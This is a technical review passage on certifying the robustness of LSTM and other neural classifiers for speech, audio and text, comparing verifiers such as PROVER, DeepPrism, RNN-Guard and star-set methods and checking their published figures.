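PROVER finds each plane in two stages. To find a lower plane A·x + B·y + C for σ(x)·tanh(y), it first picks 100 random points in the rectangle. It chooses the A, B and C that minimise the total vertical gap between the plane and the surface at these points, while keeping the plane below the surface at each one. This is a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and constraints) with only three unknowns, so a standard solver handles it quickly.

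The resulting plane may still cut through the surface between the sampled points, which would make the verifier unsound. In the second stage, PROVER therefore computes the exact minimum of the surface minus the plane over the whole rectangle and shifts the plane by that amount. Because this difference is smooth, its minimum lies at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. PROVER evaluates the difference at these few points and takes the smallest value. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior points come from an equation of degree four in σ(x). For σ(x)·y, there are no interior points to check, because a saddle has no interior minimum.

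With more samples, the plane approaches the one with the least volume between it and the surface. But choosing the closest plane for every product doesn't necessarily give the best bound on the final scores, because a plane that fits poorly on average may fit well at the inputs where the classifier comes closest to changing its answer.

To exploit this, PROVER computes five candidate planes for each bound. One uses samples from the whole rectangle, and the others use samples from the triangles formed by cutting it along either diagonal, though each plane must still be valid over the whole rectangle. PROVER then takes a weighted average of the five, using nonnegative weights that add up to one, so the result is also a valid bound. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weights to raise the final margin without making the proof invalid, although a poor choice of weights can still prevent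 PROVER from finding a proof. PROVER repeats this for each rival class and stops as soon as the margin is positive.

### A one-cell example

Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM step that has two units and starts from an empty cell state. The input is one number z between −1.2 and 1.2. Every gate of the first unit receives z, and every gate of the second receives w = 0.5z + 1, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The cell states and outputs are

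> c₁ = σ(z)·tanh(z) and h₁ = σ(z)·tanh(c₁)
>
> c₂ = σ(w)·tanh(w) and h₂ = σ(w)·tanh(c₂).

The classifier is robust if h₂ exceeds h₁ for every z. The true margin is smallest at z = 1.2, where it is about 0.10.

With one plane per bound, PROVER finds these planes, here with the gates' shared inputs collected:

> h₂ ≥ 0.04w + 0.46c₂ + 0.01 and c₂ ≥ 0.34w + 0.09
>
> h₁ ≤ −0.09z + 0.66c₁ + 0.14 and c₁ ≤ 0.34z + 0.25

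Substituting the second bound in each line into the first, and replacing w by 0.5z + 1, gives h₂ ≥ 0.098z + 0.248 and h₁ ≤ 0.134z + 0.305. The margin is therefore at least −0.036z − 0.057. At z = 1.2 this lower bound is about −0.10 (the paper reports −0.11), so the proof fails even though the property is true.

The five candidates for the lower bound on h₂ turn out to be only two different planes. One is the plane above, and the other is 0.13w + 0.63c₂ − 0.17. They fit well at opposite ends of the range:

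| Input z | True h₂ | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| 1.2 | 0.537 | 0.427 | 0.521 |

The first plane is nearly exact at z = −1.2, where the true margin is large (0.18), but is loose by 0.11 at z = 1.2, where the margin is smallest. Gradient descent converges to a mix of 31% of the first plane and 69% of the second, which gives h₂ ≥ 0.10w + 0.58c₂ − 0.11. After similar changes to the other bounds, the proved margin rises to 0.01, which is enough to complete the proof.

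The paper's account of this example contains misprints. It gives the range of the cell state c₂ as −0.79 to 0.62, but the correct range is 0.23 to 0.77. One constant in the chain of substitutions is also wrong. Both planes in the table are valid over the correct range, so the errors appear to be in the write-up, not the method.

The learned mix also helps at a larger scale. On a digit classifier with two layers of 32 LSTM units, which reads each image in four pieces, PROVER proves 39% of correctly classified images robust at ε = 0.013 with single planes and 89% with learned mixes. Ryou and colleagues also split images into seven pieces and searched for the largest change to the first piece for which they could prove robustness. PROVER took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with learned mixes. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds and proved robustness only to smaller changes.

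### Perturbing every frame

POPQORN can handle changes to all frames at once, but the Cert-RNN experiments allow only one frame to change at a time and report the smallest radius over the frames. This restriction is a reasonable model of an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible. It covers far fewer inputs than an attacker can produce by altering a recording, since faint noise usually changes every frame.

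*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a proof leaves out when it covers changes to only one frame at a time. If a sequence has two frames with one number each, changing one frame at a time gives two line segments that cross at the original input, while changing both gives the whole square around them. A proof for the segments may not hold at the square's corners.

The wider perturbation set also widens the range of every gate, which makes the relaxations looser. RNN-Guard compensates with a domain called InterZono, which stores a zonotope together with a second, simpler shape that starts as a box after each nonlinear operation. For example, for inputs from −1 to 1, the parallel lines in Cert-RNN's tanh rule have a small gap, but the zonotope between them reaches from −0.84 to 0.84. The box gives tanh's exact output range, from −0.76 to 0.76. InterZono keeps both shapes,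 using the zonotope to track relations between neurons and the box to exclude values that tanh cannot output.

On a collection of movie reviews, this raises the certified share of all test inputs from 6.80% to 14.81% for an LSTM with 32 units, with almost no change in running time. For a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell with fewer gates, the share rises only from 17.38% to 17.83%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's larger number of nonlinear operations.

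Training networks to do well under the verifier's own worst-case bound had a much larger effect. At ε = 0.03, it raised the certified share of all test reviews for the 32-unit LSTM from 0.41% with ordinary training to 65.29%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only about one percentage point, but each pass over the training data took almost an hour instead of nine seconds. The low certified shares for ordinary networks are therefore due to how those networks were trained as well as to the limits of the bounds.

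### DeepPrism's flatter planes

DeepPrism is a later attempt to improve on PROVER's planes. Lin and colleagues object that PROVER fits the upper and lower planes separately and ignores how they relate. DeepPrism fits both planes in one linear program that makes the solid between them, a box with a slanted top and bottom, small.

The volume of the solid equals the area of the rectangle times the vertical distance between the planes at the rectangle's centre, whatever their slopes. The planes can therefore tilt about their centre points without changing the volume. To choose among the tilts, DeepPrism adds the solid's surface area to the objective, since this area grows as the planes become steeper. The exact area involves square roots, so the program replaces it with the total height difference between the corners of each plane and its centre. The combined objective gives volume a weight of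 0.674 and the height difference a weight of 0.326, which were found by trying values in steps of 0.001.

Solving for the two planes one at a time with the same objective would give the same result. The distance at the centre is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's height, the area term is also a sum of one part for each plane, and no constraint involves both planes. Using a single linear program therefore saves time but does not coordinate the planes.

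Minimising the volume also predates DeepPrism. PROVER minimises the average gap at random points, which becomes the same objective with enough points, as Lin and colleagues observe. DeepPrism adds a preference for flatter planes and an objective that doesn't depend on which points are sampled. Flatter planes have smaller coefficients, so they pass on less of the uncertainty in their inputs, which may be why they help.

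On movie reviews, where ε limits the change to each number in the word embeddings, the verifiers proved these percentages robust with one plane per bound:

| ε | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 84% |
| 0.07 | 48% | 59% |
| 0.09 | 27% | 28% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 2% |

The percentages are probably shares of the correctly classified reviews, since 84% is higher than the accuracy other papers report for small LSTMs on this collection. DeepPrism leads by at most 11 points, and when ε triples, both verifiers go from verifying most reviews to verifying almost none. The first five numbers in the paper's RNN-Guard column (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) also appear in its results for spoken digits, so one of the two columns may be a copying error.

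These percentages seem inconsistent with the 0.41% that Zhang and colleagues found for an ordinarily trained LSTM at the smaller ε of 0.03. Both results use the same collection of reviews, but differences in training, review length or embedding scaling could change what a given ε means.

The comparison also leaves out PROVER's learned mixes. Lin and colleagues find that when both verifiers combine several planes, the choice of objective makes no significant difference. How the rectangle is divided matters much more. On the image classifier with four pieces and two layers, at ε = 0.020, they proved 20% of images robust with PROVER's division into triangles, 54% with four smaller rectangles and 64% with sixteen. Sixteen rectangles took 38 seconds, compared with 22 for the triangles. If the extra time is acceptable, a finer division looks more useful than a new way of fitting each plane.

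### Errors that grow with every step

The hidden state at one step enters all the gates at the next, so a loose bound early in the sequence can loosen the bounds at many later steps. The planes that bound a plain product x·y show how fast this can happen. If x varies by up to r around its centre and y by up to s, the upper and lower planes are 2rs apart. Widening both ranges by 10% widens the gap by 21%, and that gap then widens the ranges at the next step.

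Ryou and colleagues tested the effect by cutting images of handwritten digits into equal pieces and having an LSTM read the pieces in order. At ε = 0.01, with every pixel free to change, PROVER with learned mixes proved 91% of correctly classified images robust for a network that read four pieces and 63% for one that read seven. Both networks had one layer of 32 units and an accuracy of about 96%. The set of perturbed images is the same in both cases, because only the cutting differs. But the networks were trained separately, so part of the drop could come from real fragility rather than loose bounds.

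A second experiment separates the two somewhat better because it uses a single network. When only one piece of the image can change, all three verifiers tested prove a smaller ε for early pieces than for late ones. The error from the first piece passes through every later step, while the error from the last piece affects only one step. The network may still really be more sensitive to the early pieces.

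Depth has a less predictable effect. On images cut into four pieces, going from one to three LSTM layers lowers the certified share from 89% to 65% with single planes but raises it from 91% to 95% with learned mixes. Ryou and colleagues suggest the rise occurs because extra layers give gradient descent more weights to adjust.

Another way to limit the growth is to split the problem into cases at selected time steps. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split ranges that cross zero, as branch and bound does for a ReLU. The split also gives tanh and sigmoid much tighter bounds. Since splitting everywhere would produce too many cases in a long sequence, they rank the hidden states by their contribution to the final margin and split only at the most important time steps. They report more successful proofs and tighter margins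 on image benchmarks, but also longer running times.

Invariant inference avoids unrolling. An invariant is a statement about the hidden state that holds at the start and that every update preserves, for example that a certain unit stays between two values. A verifier that has proved an invariant can use it at any step, so the size of the problem no longer grows with the length of the recording. RnnVerify, as Pal and Johnson describe it, uses invariants to replace the recurrent network with an ordinary network of matching dimensions whose possible behaviours include all of the original's. It handles vanilla RNNs but not LSTMs, according to Ryou and colleagues, so it does not help with the gate products.

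### Multiplying star sets

Pal and Johnson propagate star sets through an LSTM instead of fitting planes. A star set consists of the points c + Vα, where c is a centre, V is a basis matrix and α is a vector of coefficients subject to linear constraints. Affine layers map stars to stars, and earlier work provides rules for adding stars and applying activation functions, so the only new rule needed is for the entry-by-entry product of two stars. As printed, the rule gives the product the centre c₁ ⊙ c₂ and a block-diagonal basis matrix with blocks V₁ and V₂.

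The dimensions of this rule don't match. If each star describes n neurons, the new centre has n entries but the new basis matrix has 2n rows, so the two can't be added. A more serious problem emerges from multiplying the expressions out by hand, a check that is not in the paper. With coefficient vectors α and β, the product is

> (c₁ + V₁α) ⊙ (c₂ + V₂β) = c₁ ⊙ c₂ + c₂ ⊙ V₁α + c₁ ⊙ V₂β + V₁α ⊙ V₂β.

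The first term of the printed rule is correct, but the next two terms lack the factors c₂ and c₁, and the last term is missing.

Suppose each star describes a single number between 1 and 3, with centre 2 and one coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1. The most natural way to repair the dimensions is to put V₁ and V₂ side by side in one star. The product then becomes 4 + α + β, which ranges from 2 to 6, but the true product ranges from 1 to 9.

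| Rule for [1, 3] times [1, 3] | Result |
|---|---|
| Printed star rule, read as one star | [2, 6] |
| Correct linear terms, last term omitted | [0, 8] |
| Correct linear terms, last term bounded by ±1 | [−1, 9] |
| True product | [1, 9] |

The third row is the same range that the planes for x·y gave above. It is sound, although it includes some impossible values. The first row excludes values that the product takes, so a verifier that followed the rule would be unsound.

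Correcting the missing factors would not make the rule exact, because the product of two stars is not always a star. For example, let both stars be the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Their product contains both end points, since each multiplied by itself gives itself, but it does not contain the midpoint (½, ½). A star with linear constraints contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so this product is not a star. Any sound rule therefore has to enclose the product in a larger star, and the plane-fitting verifiers work on the same problem of choosing that star well.

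The developers published their code with the NNV tool, and the code may compute products differently from the definition printed in the paper. The paper's percentages are proven only if the code computes those products soundly.

The paper also describes its experiments as exact star analysis. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that such methods are generally limited to ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions, which preserve the geometry of the sets. Sigmoid and tanh bend straight edges into curves, so a star analysis of ordinary LSTM gates can only be approximate.

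## What has been proved about speech and audio classifiers

Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on two datasets of short recordings of single spoken words. The Free Spoken Digit Dataset has 3,000 recordings of the ten digits, and Google Speech Commands has 105,829 recordings of 35 words such as "stop" and "go". Both classifiers turn each frame into ten log-mel features, which pass through a fully connected ReLU layer and then two LSTM layers.

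| | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 35 |
| Samples per frame, at 8 kHz | 256 | 1,024 |
| Units per LSTM layer | 32 | 50 |
| Accuracy on unaltered recordings | 83.6% | 80% |

PROVER allows every sample of the waveform to change simultaneously and measures the change in decibels relative to the recording's peak. With learned mixes of planes, PROVER proved 75% of the correctly classified commands robust at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. The network misclassifies a fifth of the unaltered recordings, so 46% of the correct ones is about 37% of all recordings. Results on the digits were much better, even with single planes.

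Lin and colleagues later ran PROVER and DeepPrism on the same two collections, with one plane per bound. These are the percentages they proved robust:

| Perturbation | Commands, PROVER | Commands, DeepPrism | Digits, PROVER | Digits, DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 44 | 46 | 97 | 97 |
| −95 dB | 28 | 29 | 90 | 90 |
| −90 dB | 14 | 14 | 86 | 88 |
| −85 dB | 6 | 8 | 81 | 84 |
| −80 dB | 3 | 3 | 70 | 72 |

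The DeepPrism paper doesn't state the size of its speech networks, or whether its percentages are out of all recordings or only the correctly classified ones. But its digit figures for PROVER at −90 and −80 dB are the same as in the original experiment, so the networks and the way the percentages are calculated are probably the same too. DeepPrism gains at most three percentage points over PROVER, which would be three recordings out of a hundred. It is also slightly faster on commands, at about 15 against 18 (presumably seconds per recording).

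DeepPrism proves 46% of the commands at −100 dB, the same share that PROVER proved in 2021 with learned mixes. DeepPrism does this with single planes, which take less computation. Lin and colleagues report no speech results with several planes, so DeepPrism may be able to prove more. Their comparison also includes RNN-Guard, which proves 20% of the commands at −100 dB. Two of RNN-Guard's running times for speech also appear in the movie-review results, so the suspected copying errors may extend to its column in the speech results.

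### Why the commands are harder

Ryou and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of classes. To prove a digit robust, the verifier must show that the correct class scores higher than each of the nine others. For a command, there are 34 others, and the proof fails if even one comparison fails.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If every comparison succeeded independently with the same probability, DeepPrism's 72% for digits at −80 dB would imply a success rate of 96.4% per comparison, and 34 comparisons would all succeed 29% of the time. The actual figure is 3%. At −90 dB the same calculation predicts 62%, but the actual figure is 14%. Real comparisons are not independent, since a recording that is hard to prove against one rival tends to be hard to prove against others, but allowing for this dependence would make the predicted drop even smaller.

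The margins are probably narrower as well. The command list includes similar-sounding pairs such as "three" and "tree", or "go" and "no", and if a network's scores for the two words differ only slightly, the verifier needs tight bounds.

Silence may matter too. The average digit recording has 14.7 frames that start 200 samples apart, so it lasts less than 0.4 seconds and contains little besides the word. A command clip lasts a full second and usually has near-silence around the word, where the logarithm's lower bound can drop very far. The longer frames also let a perturbation grow relative to some speech sounds. At a single frequency, it can build up four times as much over 1,024 samples as over 256. A steady tone in the speech also grows fourfold, but a hissing sound such as "s" grows only about twofold.

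Sequence length is a less likely cause. Ryou and colleagues don't give the spacing of the command frames, but if the frames didn't overlap, there would be only about eight in a second, fewer than for the digits. A direct test would be to train the same network on ten of the 35 commands and verify it again, but neither team reports one.

### How quiet the perturbations are

Speech Commands recordings are 16-bit files, in which every sample takes one of 65,536 values. A recording that uses the whole range has a peak of about 32,768 steps. The decibel levels then translate as follows:

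| Perturbation | Fraction of the peak | Steps of a full-scale 16-bit recording |
|---|---|---|
| −80 dB | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| −90 dB | 0.00003 | 1.0 |
| −100 dB | 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| −110 dB | 0.000003 | 0.1 |

Most recordings peak well below full scale, and for them the perturbation is a still smaller fraction of a step.

A perturbation at −100 dB is too small to move any sample to the next value that a 16-bit file can store. If the classifier read the file directly, the original would be the only valid file in the perturbation set, and running the network on it once would be enough to verify the property. The verifier proves the property for all real-valued perturbations in the set, which is harder, but an attacker who submits 16-bit files cannot use the additional inputs.

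PROVER's front end first resamples the commands from 16 to 8 kHz, which produces values between the 16-bit steps. With an ideal filter, changing one original sample by one step changes the resampled values by at most half a step, or about a third of a step if the sample falls between two of the new ones. The proof at −100 dB can therefore cover some altered files, especially those that differ mainly above 4 kHz, where the filter removes the difference. But just rounding the resampled values back to 16 bits can move them by half a step, which is more than the proof at −100 dB allows.

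The perturbations are also too quiet for people to hear in ordinary conditions. If a recording's peaks are played 80 dB above the quietest audible sound, a perturbation at −90 dB is 10 dB below that threshold. An ordinary microphone adds more noise than this.

Successful attacks have been much louder. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the speech-to-text system DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as phrases of their choice, with a mean distortion of −31 dB on the measure that PROVER later adopted. That is about 280 times the amplitude of a perturbation at −80 dB and 2,800 times that of one at −100 dB.

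Forcing a large system to output a particular sentence is harder than making a small classifier choose any wrong word, so the smallest perturbation that fools PROVER's command classifier could be far below −31 dB. The proofs give a lower limit on that classifier's robustness. An attack on the same network would give an upper limit, but neither Ryou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report one for speech. For most of the commands at −80 dB, therefore, nobody has proved that the classifier is robust or shown that it is fragile.

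Peak level is also an imperfect measure of what a listener notices. Speech can mask a fairly loud perturbation in the same frequency range, while a much quieter one may stand out in a pause. Attackers who exploit this masking have no reason to keep the peak low. Some attacks don't try to be inaudible. In *Adversarial Music*, for example, Li and colleagues (2019) used music to disrupt a wake-word detector.

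### Noise colours and Japanese vowels

The star-set experiments of Pal and Johnson, which perturb extracted features by 50% to 90% of their mean, give percentages of the same general size for changes that look enormous by comparison. They tested the classifier of noise colours, which is 100% accurate, on 100 sequences of each colour. The two vowel classifiers are an LSTM that is 93.51% accurate and a network with convolutions before the LSTM that is 96.49% accurate. When every feature may change at every time step, the reported certified shares are:

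| Change, relative to the mean | Noise colours | Vowels, LSTM | Vowels, convolutions and LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.33% | 74.86% | 65.89% |
| 70% | 25.67% | 27.17% | 18.78% |
| 90% | 8.33% | 8.38% | 0% |

When only one time step may change, the shares are far higher. For the vowel LSTM they are 100% at every level.

Apart from the missing front end, a percentage of the mean is an awkward unit because its size depends on where zero lies on the feature's scale. A spectral centroid is a frequency, always well above zero, so 50% of its mean is a large shift. A linear prediction coefficient can be positive or negative, and if its values average near zero, 90% of the mean may be smaller than the ordinary variation between two recordings. The percentages alone therefore can't be used to rank these experiments by difficulty.

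The vowel results are also inconsistent. At 50%, the LSTM's share is 68.21% when one feature may change at all time steps, but 74.86% when all twelve may. The second set of inputs should contain the first, so robustness over the second implies robustness over the first, and the share cannot rise. The second vowel network's share also rises, from 49.13% to 65.89%. One possible explanation is that "the mean" refers to one feature in the first case and to an average over all features in the second, so the allowed changes differ. Otherwise the analysis is wrong, which is hard to rule out given the doubts about its product rule for star sets.

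It is also unclear how many sequences the second network's percentages are out of. The network classifies 357 of 370 test sequences correctly, but its percentages give whole numbers of sequences only if they are out of 346, the number the first network classifies correctly. Pal and Johnson may have tested both networks on the same 346 sequences, or they may have divided by the wrong number.

The paper calls the nine classes vowels, but in the recordings nine men each pronounce the same two vowels in succession. The classes therefore appear to be the nine speakers, which would make this a small experiment in speaker recognition.

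### Keyword spotting with general-purpose tools

In *Towards Verification-Aware Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, Bukhari, Pearlmutter and Monahan tested existing verifiers on non-LSTM networks that classify the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. One network processed mel spectrograms as images, and the other took the raw waveform at 8 kHz as input. They ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou on 1,000 recordings with a limit of 60 seconds each. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did better than Marabou.

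Much of the difficulty was in getting the networks into the tools. The tools had limited support for one-dimensional convolutions, the natural layers for a waveform. For two-dimensional convolutions they accepted only square kernels, but a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other, and there is no particular reason for a kernel to cover the same number of steps in both. Bukhari and colleagues also found it hard to state robustness formally when the front end is complex. The input range in their printed example, from 0.08725 to 0.18725, corresponds to ε = 0.05, but if the input is a spectrogram value, that ε has no fixed meaning in decibels.

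They argue that recognisers on small devices are an important case because scaling a network down and rounding its weights to a few bits (quantisation) makes it easier to disturb. A proof for the full-precision network does not automatically hold for the quantised one, so the verifier would have to work on the version that the device runs.

The annual verification competition includes few audio problems that developers could use to improve their tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks, and none of those it describes uses audio. One that it doesn't yet describe, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, may or may not use audio.

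The file format would allow a log-mel front end to be included in the network file, but the verifier would need bounds for the logarithm. A benchmark on electrical power networks includes quadratic and trigonometric functions in this way, so the verifier treats them as further layers.

### Noise, echoes, shifts and pitch

None of the speech proofs above covers realistic levels of the noise, echo and delay that a voice assistant has to handle, such as those from a running fan, an echoing kitchen and people who start speaking a little late. Pal and Johnson say that audio systems encounter background noise, interference and distortion in practice, but they test boxes of feature values. Ryou and colleagues mention noisy surroundings and changes of voice, but their perturbation set is the box around the waveform.

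Some of these changes would be easier to verify than the box, because a few numbers describe them. Take a recording n of a fan and let its volume a range from 0 to some maximum. The altered waveform is

> s + a·n

which depends on the single number a. Pre-emphasis, the window and the Fourier transform are linear, so every entry that reaches the squaring step is a linear function of a, and PROVER's bounds apply as they stand. If they are too loose, the verifier can cut the range of a into a hundred pieces and prove each one separately, which is out of the question for thousands of samples that vary independently. The proof would hold only for that recording of that fan, at any volume up to the maximum. Mixing in ten noises would take ten numbers.

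Reverberation adds delayed and weakened copies of the sound to itself:

> s′ⱼ = sⱼ + r₁·sⱼ₋₁ + r₂·sⱼ₋₂ + …

For a given recording, this is linear in the echo strengths r₁, r₂ and so on, so the same bounds apply. But there are many more strengths to bound than before: echoes that last half a second need 4,000 at 8 kHz. If the strengths vary independently, the set also includes echo patterns that no room produces.

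A change of volume is simpler still, because multiplying the waveform by g multiplies every band energy by g² and so adds 2 log g to every log-mel feature. The altered inputs form a straight line in feature space, so a verifier could start from the features without losing precision. This holds only if the front end adds no constant before taking the logarithm.

Checking time shifts by whole samples doesn't require a verifier, because one can run the network on every shifted copy of the recording. At 8 kHz, a shift of up to 100 milliseconds in either direction gives 1,601 possible positions. If faint noise is also allowed, each position needs its own proof. At 20 seconds per proof, that takes about nine hours per recording.

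Changing a recording's speed, which also changes its pitch, is harder to verify because it requires values between the samples. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, dealt with the equivalent problem for photographs of text. Their networks first straighten curved writing by computing each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. For a sampling position p, the weight of an old pixel m is max(0, 1 − |p − m|) along each axis. They derived linear bounds on this weight for uncertain p. In one dimension, the weight gives ordinary linear interpolation between audio samples.

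But the displacement grows along the recording. Speeding up a one-second clip by 1% moves the last sample by 80 positions. To keep the uncertainty at the end below one sample, a verifier would have to cut the range from −1% to +1% into about 160 pieces. This seems feasible, but 1% is a very small change for a human voice. Raising the pitch without changing the speed requires further processing, which would need its own bounds.

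Image benchmarks already contain properties of this type. Ladner and colleagues describe one in which a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit from a few numbers, and the verifier treats the generative network and the classifier as a single network. A layer that adds fan noise or echoes could precede an audio classifier in the same way.

### Smoothing the waveform

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on gates or logarithms, but the perturbations it certifies for audio are about as quiet as those in PROVER's proofs. Park and colleagues found a median certified radius of 0.007996 for one-second spoken commands. Each clip has 16,000 samples, so the largest box inside the certified ball allows each sample to change by 0.007996/√16,000, or about 0.00006. This is 84 dB below the recordings' root-mean-square level of about 1. Peaks in speech are often 12 to 20 dB above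 that level, which puts the box at roughly −96 to −104 dB on PROVER's scale.

Besides this box, the ball contains changes that put the whole 0.008 into one sample, as a click would, at 42 dB below the root-mean-square level. PROVER's box at −100 dB excludes such a click.

The number of noisy copies may be limiting these radii more than the classifiers are. If the noise level was 0.0025, one of those tested, a radius of 0.007996 is 3.2 times the noise level. That is about the largest radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence with 10,000 copies, even if they all receive the same label. This limit would also explain why environmental sounds have exactly the same median radius. Using more copies would raise the limit only slowly. Stronger noise would raise it in proportion but make the recordings harder to classify.

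This method applies to speaker recognition with little change. When a system identifies a speaker from a fixed list, each speaker is a class. A system that accepts or rejects a claimed identity has two classes, so the radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the more likely answer under noise. The certificate depends on the stored voice sample as well as the new recording, so it no longer holds if the user enrols again.

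### From one word to a transcript

These results all concern classifiers that pick one answer from a fixed list. A dictation system produces text of unknown length and must also work out which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. Many systems do this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each frame, the network scores every letter and a blank symbol. A simple CTC decoder takes the highest-scoring symbol in each frame, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so the five frames n n – o o, where – is the blank, become "no".

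A verifier can't examine the frames one at a time, because two changes that each leave the text the same can alter it together. Suppose the frames are n n – o o, which give the text "no". If only the second frame becomes a blank, the frames are n – – o o and the text is still "no". If only the third becomes an n, the frames are n n n o o and the text is also "no". If both change, the frames are n – n o o and the text is "nno".

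Shao and colleagues give an algorithm for this, again for text in photographs. For each frame, the verifier collects the symbols it cannot rule out. If more than three remain in any frame, at least one of them would change the text, and the proof fails. Otherwise, the algorithm checks that every combination of the remaining symbols gives the original text.

T frames can give up to 3ᵀ combinations. A faster check, which the paper does not use, would go through the frames once and record how much of the text each surviving sequence has produced so far, along with its last symbol. Many sequences share the same record, so the work would grow only with the number of frames times the length of the text.

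Shao and colleagues found that the LSTM bounds loosen at every step, so the number of surviving symbols rises steeply along the sequence. In practice the algorithm usually stops because it reaches a frame with more than three surviving symbols, and rarely because there are too many combinations. They tested a CTC network of about 500,000 parameters on the first 200 correctly read images from each of six collections. When each pixel could change by 0.001, they proved that between 94.5% and 99.5% of the images were robust, depending on the collection. At 0.005 the range was 18% to 59%. An image took 49 seconds on average, and the certified share fell markedly for texts of more than nine characters.

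Speech would be much more demanding. Ten seconds of speech, with frames 10 milliseconds apart, contains 1,000 frames, compared with about 15 in PROVER's digit recordings. A transformer may handle the length better because it predicts all characters in parallel. In the same experiments, a transformer with about 700,000 parameters took 14 seconds per image, and its certified share at 0.005 was between 41% and 74.5%. Many dictation systems also replace the simple decoder with a search that keeps several candidate texts and scores them with a language model. The algorithm does not cover this kind of search.

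It is also unclear whether a proof should require an identical transcript. A missing comma would count as a failure, though it hardly matters to most users. For a voice assistant, a more useful property might be that no perturbation in the set can turn a harmless sentence into "open the door". The single pass through the frames could also check this by looking for any surviving sequence that contains the phrase. Such a proof might succeed where the stricter one fails, because it allows spelling changes elsewhere in the sentence.

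Longer text also makes randomised smoothing harder to use. Its certificate requires one answer to be clearly the most common among the noisy copies. If noise leaves each word unchanged with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a ten-word transcript is unchanged 60% of the time and a thirty-word one only 21%. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, instead combine the transcripts of noisy copies by voting on the words. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues does not extend directly to such a vote, since the transcripts may differ in length and a program first has to decide which words correspond.

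## Word substitutions as a set of input vectors

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, which the network uses to look up the token's embedding vector in a table. Many of the classifiers below use GloVe, a ready-made table derived from counts of how often words occur together. With 300 numbers per word, a 200-word review becomes 60,000 numbers.

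For an image, ε limits how far each pixel may move. For words, the perturbation set is usually a list of permitted replacements. Limiting the change in token numbers wouldn't work, because they are only positions in a list, and the words at positions 4,071 and 4,072 may have nothing in common. Embeddings consist of real numbers, but an editor can't shift an embedding by 0.01. They can only pick another word, which usually changes all 300 numbers in the embedding at once. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods that bound how fast a network's output can change, also notes that the usual distance measures do not directly apply to text.

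### Synonym lists

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each position i in a text x a set S(x, i) of permitted words, which includes the original word. The network is robust at x if the following holds:

> for every text x′ whose word at each position i belongs to S(x, i), the network gives x′ the same class as x.

Jia and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "made one of the best films", where "made" may become "accomplished" or "delivered", "best" has four alternatives and "films" has three. If the other words stay fixed, the phrase has 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions, including the original.

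The number of versions grows exponentially with length. Ten words with five options each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sentences, few enough for a computer to check. But the film reviews in IMDB, a standard test collection, have a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. At a million versions per second, checking the median review would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

Jia and colleagues took their lists, with some changes, from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit, in a table of "counter-fitted" embeddings, which someone has adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A language model then rejects candidates that make the text much less likely. In the original attack, each substitution altered the options for the next one, so the perturbation set was hard to define and a word could drift away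 from its meaning in several steps. Jia and colleagues fix the lists from the original text and allow one replacement per position. (Whether the replacements really preserve the meaning is a separate question, which a proof about the lists doesn't settle.)

Giving all synonyms the same embedding would make a network robust to synonym substitutions without verification, because the network couldn't tell the words apart. It would also merge words with opposite meanings. Synonyms form chains, and merging every chain puts 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

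### A box around each word

To apply IBP, Jia and colleagues enclose the embeddings of each word's options in the smallest possible box, defined by the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the options.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, and a word's options are (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4). The box runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second. It contains all three options, as it must for verification to be sound, but it also contains points such as (1.2, 0.4), which is not the embedding of any word. If a neuron adds the two coordinates, its value is 1.2 or 1.3 for the real options but ranges from 0.9 to 1.6 over the box, a range seven times as wide as that of the real options.

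The box fits badly because the three points lie close to a sloping line. The fit improves if the network first replaces each embedding (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), which turns the options into (1.2, 0.8), (1.3, 1.1) and (1.2, 0.4). The smallest box around these points has an area of 0.035 measured in the original coordinates, compared with 0.12 before.

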